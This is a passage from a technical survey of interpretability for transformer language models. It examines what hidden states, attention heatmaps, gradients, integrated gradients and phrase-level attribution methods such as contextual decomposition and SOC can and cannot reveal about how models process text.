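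$$D(\theta)=\lVert r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

The network's operations and $D$ are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. $D$ is not zero everywhere, because some constants make the two vectors differ, for instance those that make a head put almost all its weight on the first token where the texts differ. Random starting values therefore have zero probability of giving both texts the same vector, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that training by gradient descent preserves this property. Billions of comparisons in six language models found no two texts with the same vector.

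The proof does not cover networks with rounded constants or non-smooth functions, and does not provide a practical way to recover a text from its last vector. Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm needs the hidden states at every position of a layer. It works from left to right, trying tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces the hidden state at the current position. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies the same problem in GPT-2, also treats efficient computation as the difficulty, since only one text can be correct.

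The proof means that someone reading a heatmap cannot conclude that a vector stands for one word just because that word can in principle be recovered from it. The vector at the end of a long review identifies every word in the review. Most experiments measure how easily a simple method can extract a particular word, which varies between positions and layers.

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear maps to identify the token at each position in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and several sentence-embedding models. Accuracy was high in the first layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, recovered somewhat, and dropped again near the end. The middle layers' performance on many tests of meaning also stagnated or declined, so they did not make up for the loss by representing meaning better. The results are not directly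 comparable with Brunner and colleagues' 93 percent, because these maps had to choose from the whole vocabulary instead of the tokens of one text.

A hidden state may also lose information about its token because the network is combining that token with others. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear maps to identify the current token and its neighbours from the hidden states of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", accuracy for both the current and the preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers, which did not happen at other tokens. Words that the tokenizer splits into pieces showed the same pattern. For example, Llama-2-7b receives "northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means anything related to the word.

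Feucht and colleagues suggest that the network replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole word or name. To test this, they searched Wikipedia articles for sequences with strong erasure. Split words or names made up 44.9 percent of the sequences found in Llama-2-7b but only 5 percent in Llama-3-8b, and in both models the search missed nearly all the split words and names in the text. Erasure is therefore an unreliable way to find them, though it may still occur when the network combines their pieces. If the suggestion is right, the label "astern" on a heatmap of a middle layer would be wrong, because the vector there would represent "northeastern".

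*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes three phases of mixing in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. In the first fifth of the layers or less, attention is spread widely and mixes many tokens. Attention sinks then dominate until about 85 percent of the way through the network, which limits further mixing. In the last layers, many heads attend mainly to a few specific positions, often the current or previous one.

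Their mixing score is the average entropy of the attention weights, which is high when a head spreads its weight evenly and low when it concentrates it. The score therefore has the same weaknesses as the weights. The phases may also depend on the model's design. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) finds them in an ordinary transformer, but reports that models with gated attention have no clear middle phase of this kind.

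Even where mixing stops in the middle layers, a position does not go back to representing a single word, because the residual connection carries the earlier mixture forward. Rizwan and colleagues also found tokens hardest to identify in the middle of the network. If Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues are right that little new information reaches each position there, mixing cannot be the only cause, and the layers must also be transforming what each position already holds.

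A text-generating model computes the probabilities of the next word from the final vector at the current position. In the last layers, each vector must therefore both store context for later positions and help predict the next word. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, trained linear maps to identify the previous token at different layers of a small 12-layer transformer. The typical probability that the maps gave to the correct token fell from about 12 percent after the tenth layer to 2 percent after the twelfth.

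Kim then built models that use one network to store context and another to predict the next word. In the larger versions, the context network kept the information about the previous token up to its last layer, while the prediction network gradually lost it as its predictions improved. An ordinary transformer has to use the same vector for both tasks. After processing "The film is not", it predicts the next word from the final vector at the last position, although a heatmap would still label that position "not".

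## What a gradient measures and where it misses the transformation

Gradient heatmaps score the input embeddings, each of which belongs to a single token. They therefore avoid the labelling problem of attention in deep layers, where each hidden state mixes many tokens. The gradient also covers every layer between the embedding and the output, but it multiplies the layers' derivatives together, and the product does not show what any one layer did.

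Write $H^{(l)}$ for all the hidden states after layer $l$, and $\theta_c$ for the learned vector that turns the last hidden state at the classification token into the score $f_c$. In a 12-layer network, the chain rule for differentiating nested functions gives

$$\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}=\theta_c^\top\,\frac{\partial h^{(12)}_{\text{cls}}}{\partial H^{(11)}}\,\frac{\partial H^{(11)}}{\partial H^{(10)}}\cdots\frac{\partial H^{(1)}}{\partial x_i}.$$

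Each factor after $\theta_c$ is a matrix that describes how one layer responds to small changes around the current input. The product contains one number for each of the 768 entries of the embedding. To simplify, suppose every factor is a single number. Then a network that reverses the sign of a quantity in its third layer and reverses it back in its ninth has the same product as a network that never reverses it.

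The product also adds up a token's effects on the output along all routes through the network. If a small change in the embedding of "not" raises the score by 3 units through one attention head and lowers it by 3 through another, the derivative is zero. This correctly gives the net effect but doesn't show what each head contributed.

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) consider this insensitivity to the inner workings desirable. They argue that two networks with the same output for every input should receive the same token scores, a requirement they call implementation invariance. The requirement makes sense for finding out which inputs mattered, because two training runs can arrive at different constants for the same function. But a method that meets it cannot distinguish two ways of computing the same function, so it cannot explain how a network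 transforms words into phrases.

### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient gives a linear approximation of the network near one input. Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity from contribution, and in a linear model both have exact values. For example, if the score is $5a+b$ with $a=0.1$ and $b=2$, the model is five times as sensitive to $a$ as to $b$, but $a$ contributes only 0.5 to the score of 2.5, while $b$ contributes 2.

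Gradient × input calculates contributions as if the network were linear, so the result can be far off for a nonlinear network. For $f(x)=x^2$ at $x=3$, the derivative is 6, so gradient × input assigns a contribution of 18 to the only input, even though the function's output is 9.

### Flat regions

Sundararajan and colleagues use a tiny network to show that the gradient can also miss an input entirely:

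$$f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x).$$

The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays there. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, so gradient saliency and gradient × input are both zero. Yet changing the input from 2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. This failure is called saturation.

Classifiers often have a flat region at their final step, where the gradient is close to zero. If the score for "negative" is 8 higher than the score for "positive", the probability of a negative review is 0.9997, and its derivative with respect to that difference is only 0.0003. Differentiating the score instead of the probability avoids this flat region, but the nonlinear units inside the network can have their own.

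One proposed remedy is to include second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient changes. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine them with attention paths and the effect of masking each token. They argue that second derivatives remain informative when the gradient vanishes. They illustrate the vanishing gradient with the smooth function $\log(1+e^z)$, which is nearly flat when $z$ is well below zero.

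Their example only weakly supports the remedy. At $z=-5$, the first and second derivatives are both about 0.007. An approximation that uses both predicts that raising $z$ to 5 will add 0.4 to the output, but the actual increase is 5. Second derivatives at the input help only if the function curves there, and in the tiny network above, every derivative at $x=2$ is zero. The masking part of Pramanik and colleagues' method avoids this limitation because it makes a large change instead of an infinitesimal one.

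### From a vector to a score

The gradient for a token is a vector, and each way of reducing it to one number discards different information. Suppose the gradient is (3, −3) and the token's embedding is (1, 1). The gradient's length is $\sqrt{18}$, or about 4.24, so the token looks important. The gradient's dot product with the embedding is $3-3=0$, so by this measure the token looks irrelevant. The average of the gradient's entries is also 0, while the sum of their absolute values is 6.

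The gradient's length and its dot product with the embedding measure the effects of changing the embedding in different directions. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) proves that the length gives the largest effect that a small step of fixed size can have. In the example, that step is along (1, −1). The dot product gives the effect of stretching or shrinking the embedding along its own direction, which is zero here because the contributions of the two entries cancel out.

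Neither direction necessarily leads to another word. If a possible replacement has the embedding (0, 2), the change is (−1, 1), and the linear approximation (the dot product of the gradient and this change) predicts that the score will fall by 6. Replacing a token can therefore change the score a lot even when the token's gradient × input value is zero. The prediction is rough because the distance between two words is not infinitesimal.

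### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to repair saturation. The method starts from a baseline $b$, an input that is supposed to contain no information, and moves all the embeddings together along a straight line to their actual values. It averages the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-b_i)\cdot\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(b+t(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt .$$

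For the tiny network with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the derivative is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole difference between the two outputs. In general, the token scores satisfy

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i=f(x)-f(b),$$

a property called completeness.

Integrated gradients can also divide credit between redundant words. Let $f=1-\max(0,1-x_1-x_2)$, with both inputs equal to 1. The gradients are zero, and deleting either input alone leaves $f$ unchanged because the other is sufficient. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign 0.5 to each input.

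A computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5 percent of the correct difference, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was so nonlinear. They also applied the method to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. The scores showed that sensible cues affected the prediction, such as "how many" for a number, but also that the name "charles" mistakenly counted toward a yes-or-no answer. An engineer can use this finding without knowing how the network processed the name.

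Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how to divide it among the inputs. Integrated gradients use a straight line from the baseline to the input, and other paths can give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values, but averaging over several paths can also meet this condition. For $f=\min(x_1,x_2)$ with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to $x_1$ because it is the smaller input all along the path. Changing the inputs from zero to their actual values one at a time, and averaging the scores over both orders, assigns 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

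### The baseline and the path

A black image is a valid input that shows nothing, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline for text, although they acknowledge that it does not correspond to any valid input. They reason that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so a zero vector represents the extreme case of an unimportant word.

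*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four possible baselines for RoBERTa: zeros, the embedding of the mask token, the embedding of the padding token used to fill up short texts, and the average of all embeddings. The paper leaves the special tokens unchanged in the baseline, so their scores are zero, and warns that scores are reliable only with a suitable baseline.

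The choice of baseline can determine whether a token receives any credit. For the tiny network with an input of 2, a baseline of 0 gives a score of 1, while a baseline of 1 gives a score of 0. Both scores are correct, because each measures the change in output from a different baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that all of them make assumptions and that researchers should report the baseline and path along with any heatmap.

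Another problem is that the points between the baseline and the input, such as (1, −0.5) halfway from zero to an embedding of (2, −1), may be far from the embedding of any word. The network's gradients there depend on how it handles vectors it never received in training. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the straight line with a path that stays closer to real words. At each step, the method selects a word near the current point and adjusts that word's vector just enough to keep every entry moving steadily towards the baseline.

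They tested two versions on three BERT-type models and three collections of film reviews. Both brought the path closer to real words in every case. In seven of the nine cases, removing the fifth of the words scored highest by at least one of the new versions reduced the model's confidence more than removing the fifth scored highest by ordinary integrated gradients. The clearest exception was RoBERTa on IMDb, where the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.708 to 0.484 but the loss of confidence also fell, from 0.226 to 0.198. Staying near real words seems to help, but it does not guarantee a better ranking of the words. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) is similar, but starts from equally spaced points on the straight line and looks for words near each of them.

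Even if every point were close to a real word, the whole sentence could still be meaningless, because all its words move towards the baseline at once. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) moves one word at a time and leaves the others in place, with the mask token as the baseline where possible. Before any rescaling, the gradients for one word therefore add up exactly to the change in output when the mask replaces that word, which can also be computed without gradients by running the network twice.

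The mask token is a natural baseline only for models trained with it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it for a diffusion language model, which learns to treat the mask as missing information by filling in masked positions during training. Models that write from left to right have no such token, and both zeros and padding are unfamiliar to them. The mask solves this problem only at the start of the path, because most of the path consists of blends of mask and word, which do not occur in training.

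### Attention and gradients in one formula

Lopardo and colleagues derived the exact gradient for a classifier with a single attention layer. The formula shows why attention and gradient heatmaps sometimes agree, and what the attention weights leave out. For one head, let $\alpha_t$ be the weight on token $t$, and let $c_t=W_\ell v_t$ be the score that its value vector would produce alone, where $W_\ell$ is the final linear layer. The output is then $f=\sum_t\alpha_t c_t$, and the gradient is

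$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t}=\alpha_t\left[W_v^\top W_\ell^\top+\frac{c_t-f}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,W_k^\top q\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the token's value vector. The second is the effect of changing its key, which moves attention towards or away from the token and matters only if the token's own score $c_t$ differs from the average $f$. Both terms are multiplied by $\alpha_t$, so a token with almost no attention weight has almost no gradient. Lopardo and colleagues suggest that this accounts for some of the correlation between the two kinds of heatmap. But the gradient also depends on the value matrix and the final layer, which determine whether the token counts for or against the label.

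Taking the dot product with the embedding gives gradient × input. If $s_t$ is the attention score before the softmax, the result is

$$x_t\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t}=\alpha_t\big[c_t+s_t(c_t-f)\big].$$

Suppose a text has two tokens. "The" has an attention score of 1 and a value vector that contributes nothing to the output ($c=0$), while "interesting" has an attention score of 0 and $c=1$. Softmax turns the scores into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.27. An attention heatmap ranks "The" first. Gradient × input improves on this by giving "interesting" 0.27 and "The" −0.20. The score for "The" is negative because enlarging its embedding would take attention away from "interesting". However, the two scores add up to only 0.07, about a quarter of the output.

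The formula applies to a network without residual connections or feed-forward blocks, in which each value vector depends on only one token. Lopardo and colleagues caution that it may not hold for deeper models. In those models, each layer's weights and value vectors depend on the whole text, and the gradient multiplies the effects of all the layers.

### Why the scores do not add up in a transformer

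The missing amount in the example has a systematic cause. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) checks layer by layer whether gradient × input satisfies conservation, the requirement that token scores add up to the output. The gradient × input score of any vector $z$ in the network is $R(z)=z\cdot\partial f/\partial z$. A layer conserves relevance if the scores of its inputs and the scores of its outputs have the same total.

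For an attention head, let $x_i$ be the vectors that the head adds up, $x'_j$ the vectors from which it computes its queries, and $y_j$ its outputs. Assuming for simplicity that the attention scores and the vectors both average to zero, Ali and colleagues obtain

$$\sum_i R(x_i)+\sum_j R(x'_j)=\sum_j R(y_j)+2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(s_{:j},x)^\top\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

The last term contains the covariance between the attention scores and the vectors, with the attention weights as probabilities. It is rarely zero, because the head computes the scores from those same vectors. The layer creates or loses relevance depending on the term's sign. As in the $x^2$ example, the same input supplies both the content and part of the weight that multiplies it. In the two-token example, the query also has a score of −0.20, which brings the total to −0.12 even though the output is positive.

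Layer normalization causes a more severe loss. It divides a vector by its own standard deviation, so doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged. If a vector $x$ reaches the rest of the network only through this step, then $f(\lambda x)=f(x)$ for every positive $\lambda$. Differentiating with respect to $\lambda$ at $\lambda=1$ gives

$$x\cdot\nabla f(x)=0 .$$

For instance, (4, 1, 1) and (8, 2, 2) both become (1.41, −0.71, −0.71). If the output is the second of these numbers, the gradient at (4, 1, 1) is (0, 0.35, −0.35). The gradient's length is 0.5, so the network is sensitive to the vector, but its dot product with (4, 1, 1) is zero.

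Real networks add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance to avoid division by zero. Ali and colleagues show that a tiny share of the relevance therefore survives:

$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+\mathrm{Var}(x)}\sum_i R(y_i).$$

With a variance of 1 and a constant of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 of the total score remains. BERT passes the sum of the old vector and attention's output to the next step only through a normalization, so the sum's total score is almost zero in every layer and at every position. GPT-2 normalizes before each step, and its residual connection carries the original vector around the normalization, so the total need not be close to zero.

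Integrated gradients remain complete in principle, but a normalization can make them hard to compute. Suppose a network first normalizes an embedding whose variance is 1, using the same small constant. On a path from zero, the normalized vector reaches 95 percent of its final size within the first 1 percent of the distance, so a sum over a few dozen evenly spaced points would miss most of the change. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking the total against the difference in output, which would reveal the error.

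Ali and colleagues also summed the gradient × input scores in trained transformers. In one that classified handwritten digits, the sum was almost anticorrelated with the output. The sums matched the output much better when the researchers treated the attention weights and the normalization's divisor as constants during differentiation. This fix is a relevance propagation method.

The ranking can still be useful when the total is wrong. In another test, Ali and colleagues replaced all the words of a sentence with placeholders, restored them in order of importance, and recorded the average probability of the correct label. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, this was 0.664 for a random order, 0.712 for attention in the last layer and 0.847 for gradient × input. Holding only the attention weights constant raised the last figure to 0.855, and holding only the divisor constant raised it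 to 0.907. Normalization therefore appears to harm the ranking more than attention does.

### The case for gradients

Bastings and Filippova prefer gradients to attention weights mainly because gradients cover the whole computation. Sundararajan and colleagues earlier made a related argument about LSTMs with attention, where a token can affect the output through the memory cell and recurrent state as well as through attention.

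Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients, since they could use the gradients instead. Computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. They cite work by Ding and colleagues that found better word alignments with gradient-type methods than with attention, even in translation, where attention heatmaps began.

Ali and colleagues' results largely support this preference for gradients as a measure of importance. On all seven of their text datasets, restoring words in order of gradient × input score worked better than using last-layer attention or attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights across layers. When they removed the lowest-scoring words first, gradient × input preserved the output better than rollout on only four of the seven.

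This defence concerns which tokens mattered. Every step of the computation from input to output affects the gradient, but nobody can recover those steps from it.

### Large text-generating models

A text-generating model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so computing a gradient requires choosing which output to differentiate. The usual choice is the score of one next token. Liu and colleagues tested this choice on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They set the embeddings of the 5, 10 and 20 percent of input tokens ranked highest by each method to zero and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct next token. The table gives the results for LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word depends on the wider context. More negative numbers mean the method found tokens with a larger effect.

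| Model | Random tokens | Gradient length | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.26 | −1.30 | −1.28 | −1.19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.23 | −1.16 | −1.12 | −0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.35 | −1.68 | −1.72 | −1.71 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.29 | −1.34 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.42 | −1.64 | −1.56 | −0.69 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.29 | −1.78 | −1.70 | −1.50 |

All the gradient methods did much better than chance. Integrated gradients, which have the strongest theoretical justification, did no better than the simpler methods and sometimes much worse, except on a translation task, where they were the best method for the larger Gemma model. Liu and colleagues approximated the integral with only 20 points on the path, the bottom of the range Sundararajan and colleagues recommended, so approximation error may account for some of the weak results.

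Liu and colleagues also proposed scores that do not depend on a particular next token. The usual measure of change in the whole set of probabilities is at its minimum at the actual input, so its gradient there is zero. They used its curvature instead, and in another version the length of the final hidden state, which controls how confident the prediction is. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the better of these two versions significantly outperformed the better of gradient × input and integrated gradients. Even so, they describe their scores as measuring sensitivity "without reference to a model's internal transformer architecture". They attribute the high scores of some early tokens to attention sinks.

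Other comparisons rank the methods differently. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses token scores to steer a model's behaviour, found integrated gradients more reliable than plain or smoothed gradients in language models and in models that also process images. Pramanik and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using 2,000 texts, each combining an irrelevant story passage with a science passage containing the answer to a question. In all four of their models, integrated gradients put more weight on the story than on the relevant words.

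That result is weaker than it looks. Pramanik and colleagues scale the scores to add up to 1, then subtract the story's share from the relevant words' share. Their own method never produces negative scores, so its result cannot exceed 1 under this definition, yet they report values from 4.25 to 5.10. Two language models chose the relevant words, so the test measures agreement with those choices, not faithfulness to the computation of the model being explained.

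Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compared attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They randomly set token embeddings to zero, with probabilities that depended on the token scores, and kept the expected number of retained tokens the same for every method. An earlier version of the test had favoured methods that kept more of the text.

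When Huang and Chan kept mainly the high-scoring tokens, gradient saliency, gradient × input and integrated gradients averaged about 0.50 for one model and 0.46 to 0.47 for the other, on a scale where higher is better. Last-layer attention did about as well, at 0.49 and 0.46, while random scores reached 0.43 and 0.37. When they removed the high-scoring tokens, the gradient methods reached 0.86–0.88 in one model, compared with 0.78 for random scores, but in the other model both were at about 0.50. The advantage over random scores generally appeared only at settings above one half, where the test kept or removed a large part of the text. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models needed the additional context or the methods had ranked the top tokens wrongly. They computed integrated gradients with only 16 points.

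One of Huang and Chan's examples is a long negative review that contains the phrase "very little positive". Most of the methods tended to select "positive" or single words near it rather than the whole phrase. Their own method, which combines gradients with attention, selected all three words. The reader still has to work out that "very little" reverses the meaning of "positive", because the heatmap only marks the words as important.

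## Why scores for single words cannot express the meaning of a phrase

The phrase "very little positive" expresses a criticism that none of its words expresses alone. A heatmap gives each token one score, so it cannot show an effect of the phrase as a whole. A reader who wants a score for the phrase can only add up the scores of its words.

An explanation that works this way is an additive attribution: the importance of a group of tokens is the sum of the tokens' scores. Integrated gradients invite this reading because of their completeness: the scores add up to the change in the output. An interaction is an effect of two or more tokens together that is not the sum of their separate effects. For two tokens it is

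$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first only}) - f(\text{second only}) + f(\text{neither}),$$

where each $f$ is the network's output when only those tokens are present. An additive attribution can be right about every group of tokens only if there are no interactions.

### Two functions with the same scores

Let an input of 1 mean that a word is present and 0 that it is absent. Two simple functions agree when both words are present and when neither is, but differ when only one is present.

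| Words present | $x_1x_2$ | $(x_1+x_2)/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Each input, $x_1$ or $x_2$, is 1 if its word is present and 0 if it is absent. The product $x_1x_2$ is 1 only when both words are present, while the average $(x_1+x_2)/2$ is ½ when just one is. The interaction, which is the effect of both words together minus the sum of their separate effects, is therefore 1 for the product and 0 for the average. Yet integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each word a score of ½ in both functions. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal $t$, so the product's derivative with respect to either input is $t$, which has a mean of ½ over the path. The average's derivative is ½ everywhere.

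Deleting one word at a time distinguishes the product from the average, because each deletion lowers the product by 1 and the average by ½. But deletion cannot distinguish the product from $x_1+x_2-1$, which also equals 1 with both words present and 0 with only one. Gradient × input cannot distinguish them either, because it gives each word a score of 1 in both functions. The two functions differ only when both words are absent, where the product is 0 and $x_1+x_2-1$ is −1.

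A better way of choosing the scores would not remove the problem. Ten words have 1,024 possible combinations of present and absent, and a network can give each combination a different output. An additive attribution must describe all these outputs with eleven numbers, one for each word and one for the empty text.

### Three accounts of "not interesting"

*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) uses the phrase "not interesting" to compare different kinds of score. The made-up classifier that reverses the value of an adjective after "not" allows an exact comparison. It gives "interesting" alone +2, "not" alone 0, and the two together −2.

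| Method | "not" | "interesting" | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (delete and measure the change) | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| Shapley values (additive) | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Each word and the phrase scored on its own | 0 | +2 | −2 |

The occlusion score for "interesting" is accurate for this sentence, but a reader could easily conclude that the classifier treats the word as a criticism.

A word's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is its average effect on the total when the words are added one at a time in every possible order. "Interesting" raises the total by 2 if it comes first and lowers it by 2 if it comes after "not", so its score is 0. The score for "not" is −2. Integrated gradients give the same two scores if the classifier's rule is the formula $2x_{\text{int}}(1-2x_{\text{not}})$. A classifier that ignored adjectives and subtracted 2 for every "not" would also receive these scores,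 but it would give "The film is interesting" a total of 0, while the first classifier gives it +2.

The last row contains information missing from the others. "Interesting" is positive, "not" is neutral, and the phrase is negative, so the combination must have contributed −4. Jin and colleagues aimed to compute such a row for every phrase in a sentence given to a trained network.

### Contextual decomposition

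Scoring a phrase on its own is difficult because the network has processed it as part of a sentence. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) proposed contextual decomposition as a solution for LSTMs. It splits every hidden state into two parts, $h=\beta+\gamma$, where $\beta$ comes from the chosen phrase alone and $\gamma$ contains everything that involves other words.

The split passes through the network one operation at a time. A matrix multiplication applies to each part separately, so it causes no difficulty. When an LSTM gate multiplies two quantities, the product has four terms:

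$$(\beta_a+\gamma_a)(\beta_b+\gamma_b)=\beta_a\beta_b+\beta_a\gamma_b+\gamma_a\beta_b+\gamma_a\gamma_b .$$

Only $\beta_a\beta_b$ stays with the phrase. The two mixed terms are interactions between the phrase and its context, and they go to $\gamma$. A nonlinear function $\sigma$ has no natural split, so the method averages the effect of adding $\beta$ with and without the context. Leaving out the learned constants, the phrase's new part is

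$$\beta'=\tfrac12\big[\sigma(\beta+\gamma)-\sigma(\gamma)\big]+\tfrac12\big[\sigma(\beta)-\sigma(0)\big].$$

After the last step, the output layer converts $\beta$ into the phrase's score.

Murdoch and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a review containing "used to be my favorite". Gradient × input, integrated gradients and two other methods all scored "favorite" as neutral or negative, although the word is generally strongly positive. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The decomposition is still approximate, and *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that the way the method divides credit between a phrase and the phrase's interactions is a further source of error.

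Jin and colleagues set two requirements for a phrase score. It should be non-additive, meaning that it is not simply the sum of the scores of the phrase's words. It should also be context independent, meaning that it stays the same when the words around the phrase change. Without context independence, one cannot tell how much a combination adds, because the scores of the parts already include some of the effect of combining them.

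Contextual decomposition is non-additive, but it violates context independence because the formula for $\beta'$ contains $\gamma$. Suppose $\sigma$ keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, and the phrase's part is $\beta=1$. If the context contributes $\gamma=0$, then $\beta'$ is 1. If it contributes $\gamma=-2$, the first bracket becomes $0-0$ and $\beta'$ falls to ½. The word "interesting" can therefore receive different scores in two sentences, even when we want to score it alone. A later version of the method replaced this formula with $\sigma(\beta)$, but its scores still depend on the context because it divides the learned constants between the phrase and the rest according to the sizes of their parts.

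### Sampling the context

Jin and colleagues' repair is to vary the context and average the results. In their sampling and occlusion method (SOC), a language model trained on the same kind of text proposes replacements for the words near the phrase. For each set of replacements, the classifier runs once with the phrase and once with padding tokens in its place. The score is the average difference:

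$$\phi(p)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c\in S}\big[s(p,c)-s(\text{padding},c)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the classifier's score, and $S$ is the set of sampled contexts $c$. When the method scores "interesting" in "The film is not interesting", the language model might replace "not" with "very" or "quite". The score then depends much less on the "not" in the original sentence. Jin and colleagues used 20 samples and replaced 10 neighbouring words. In longer texts, distant words stay in place, so the score is only approximately independent of context. A second method, SCD, applies the same sampling inside contextual decomposition, replacing the fixed $\gamma$ with values from many contexts.

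They tested the methods on film reviews from SST-2. They correlated the scores for single words with the coefficients of a linear classifier that ignores word order, and the scores for phrases with sentiment ratings from human annotators.

| Method | BERT, words | BERT, phrases | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Phrase given to the model alone | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
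| GradSHAP (additive) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| SCD | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| SOC | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) clearly improves on contextual decomposition alone, especially in BERT, but its advantage over additive scores is smaller than the theory might suggest. GradSHAP, an additive method that combines integrated gradients with Shapley values, scores phrases in BERT almost exactly as well as SCD does. A likely reason is that the sentiment of many phrases in reviews is close to the sum of their words' sentiments, so an average over all phrases barely measures how well a method handles negation.

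Jin and colleagues also showed people several visualizations of BERT's predictions and asked them to rank the visualizations by how much they would trust the model. SOC ranked significantly higher than GradSHAP and the later version of contextual decomposition. Like the correlations with human ratings, this is evidence that the explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful.

In another experiment, which comes closer to testing faithfulness, they trained an LSTM on the usual reviews plus single words with reversed labels. It classified sentences as accurately as before but got isolated words wrong. Scores produced by giving this network each word by itself had a correlation of −0.38, while the correlations for SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60. A network's response to an isolated word can therefore misrepresent the word's role in a sentence, and sampling contexts avoids that error.

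### Why attention does not add

Interactions are built into how a transformer processes text. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proved that a simplified transformer cannot represent any additive model except trivial ones whose output is constant or depends only on the first token.

The proof uses texts that repeat one word. If "perfect" has a weight of 1.5 in an additive model, one "perfect" should add 1.5 to the score and two should add 3. In a transformer, identical tokens have identical value vectors and the attention weights add up to 1, so the weighted sum of two or ten copies of a vector is the vector itself. The rest of the layer and every later layer therefore receive the same input however long the text is, so the score cannot grow with the number of repetitions.

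The proof leaves out the position vectors that real transformers add to their embeddings. These vectors make the copies different, so a network could in principle count the copies. BERT's classification token also carries information about length, because if all attention scores are equal, its weight is one half in a text of one word and one third in a text of two. Leemann and colleagues reply that using position vectors in this way would require a network to undo the softmax for every possible text, which they consider impossible for a network of reasonable size.

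Their experiments support this. They trained unmodified BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models on artificial texts in which each of ten words had a fixed weight, and a text's correct score was the sum of those weights. For texts that only repeated "perfect", the score should have risen with each repetition. The transformers' scores stayed nearly constant, while a small network without attention learned the increase fairly well. Both kinds of model had been trained on random mixtures of words, so these repetitive texts differed from the training data of both.

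The theorem concerns a single set of weights that must work for all texts. A heatmap has to approximate the network only near one text, so the theorem does not show that every additive heatmap is inaccurate. It does suggest using a different kind of approximation. Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, which gives each token $t$ a value $v(t)$ and an importance $s(t)$ and combines them as attention does:

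$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}} .$$

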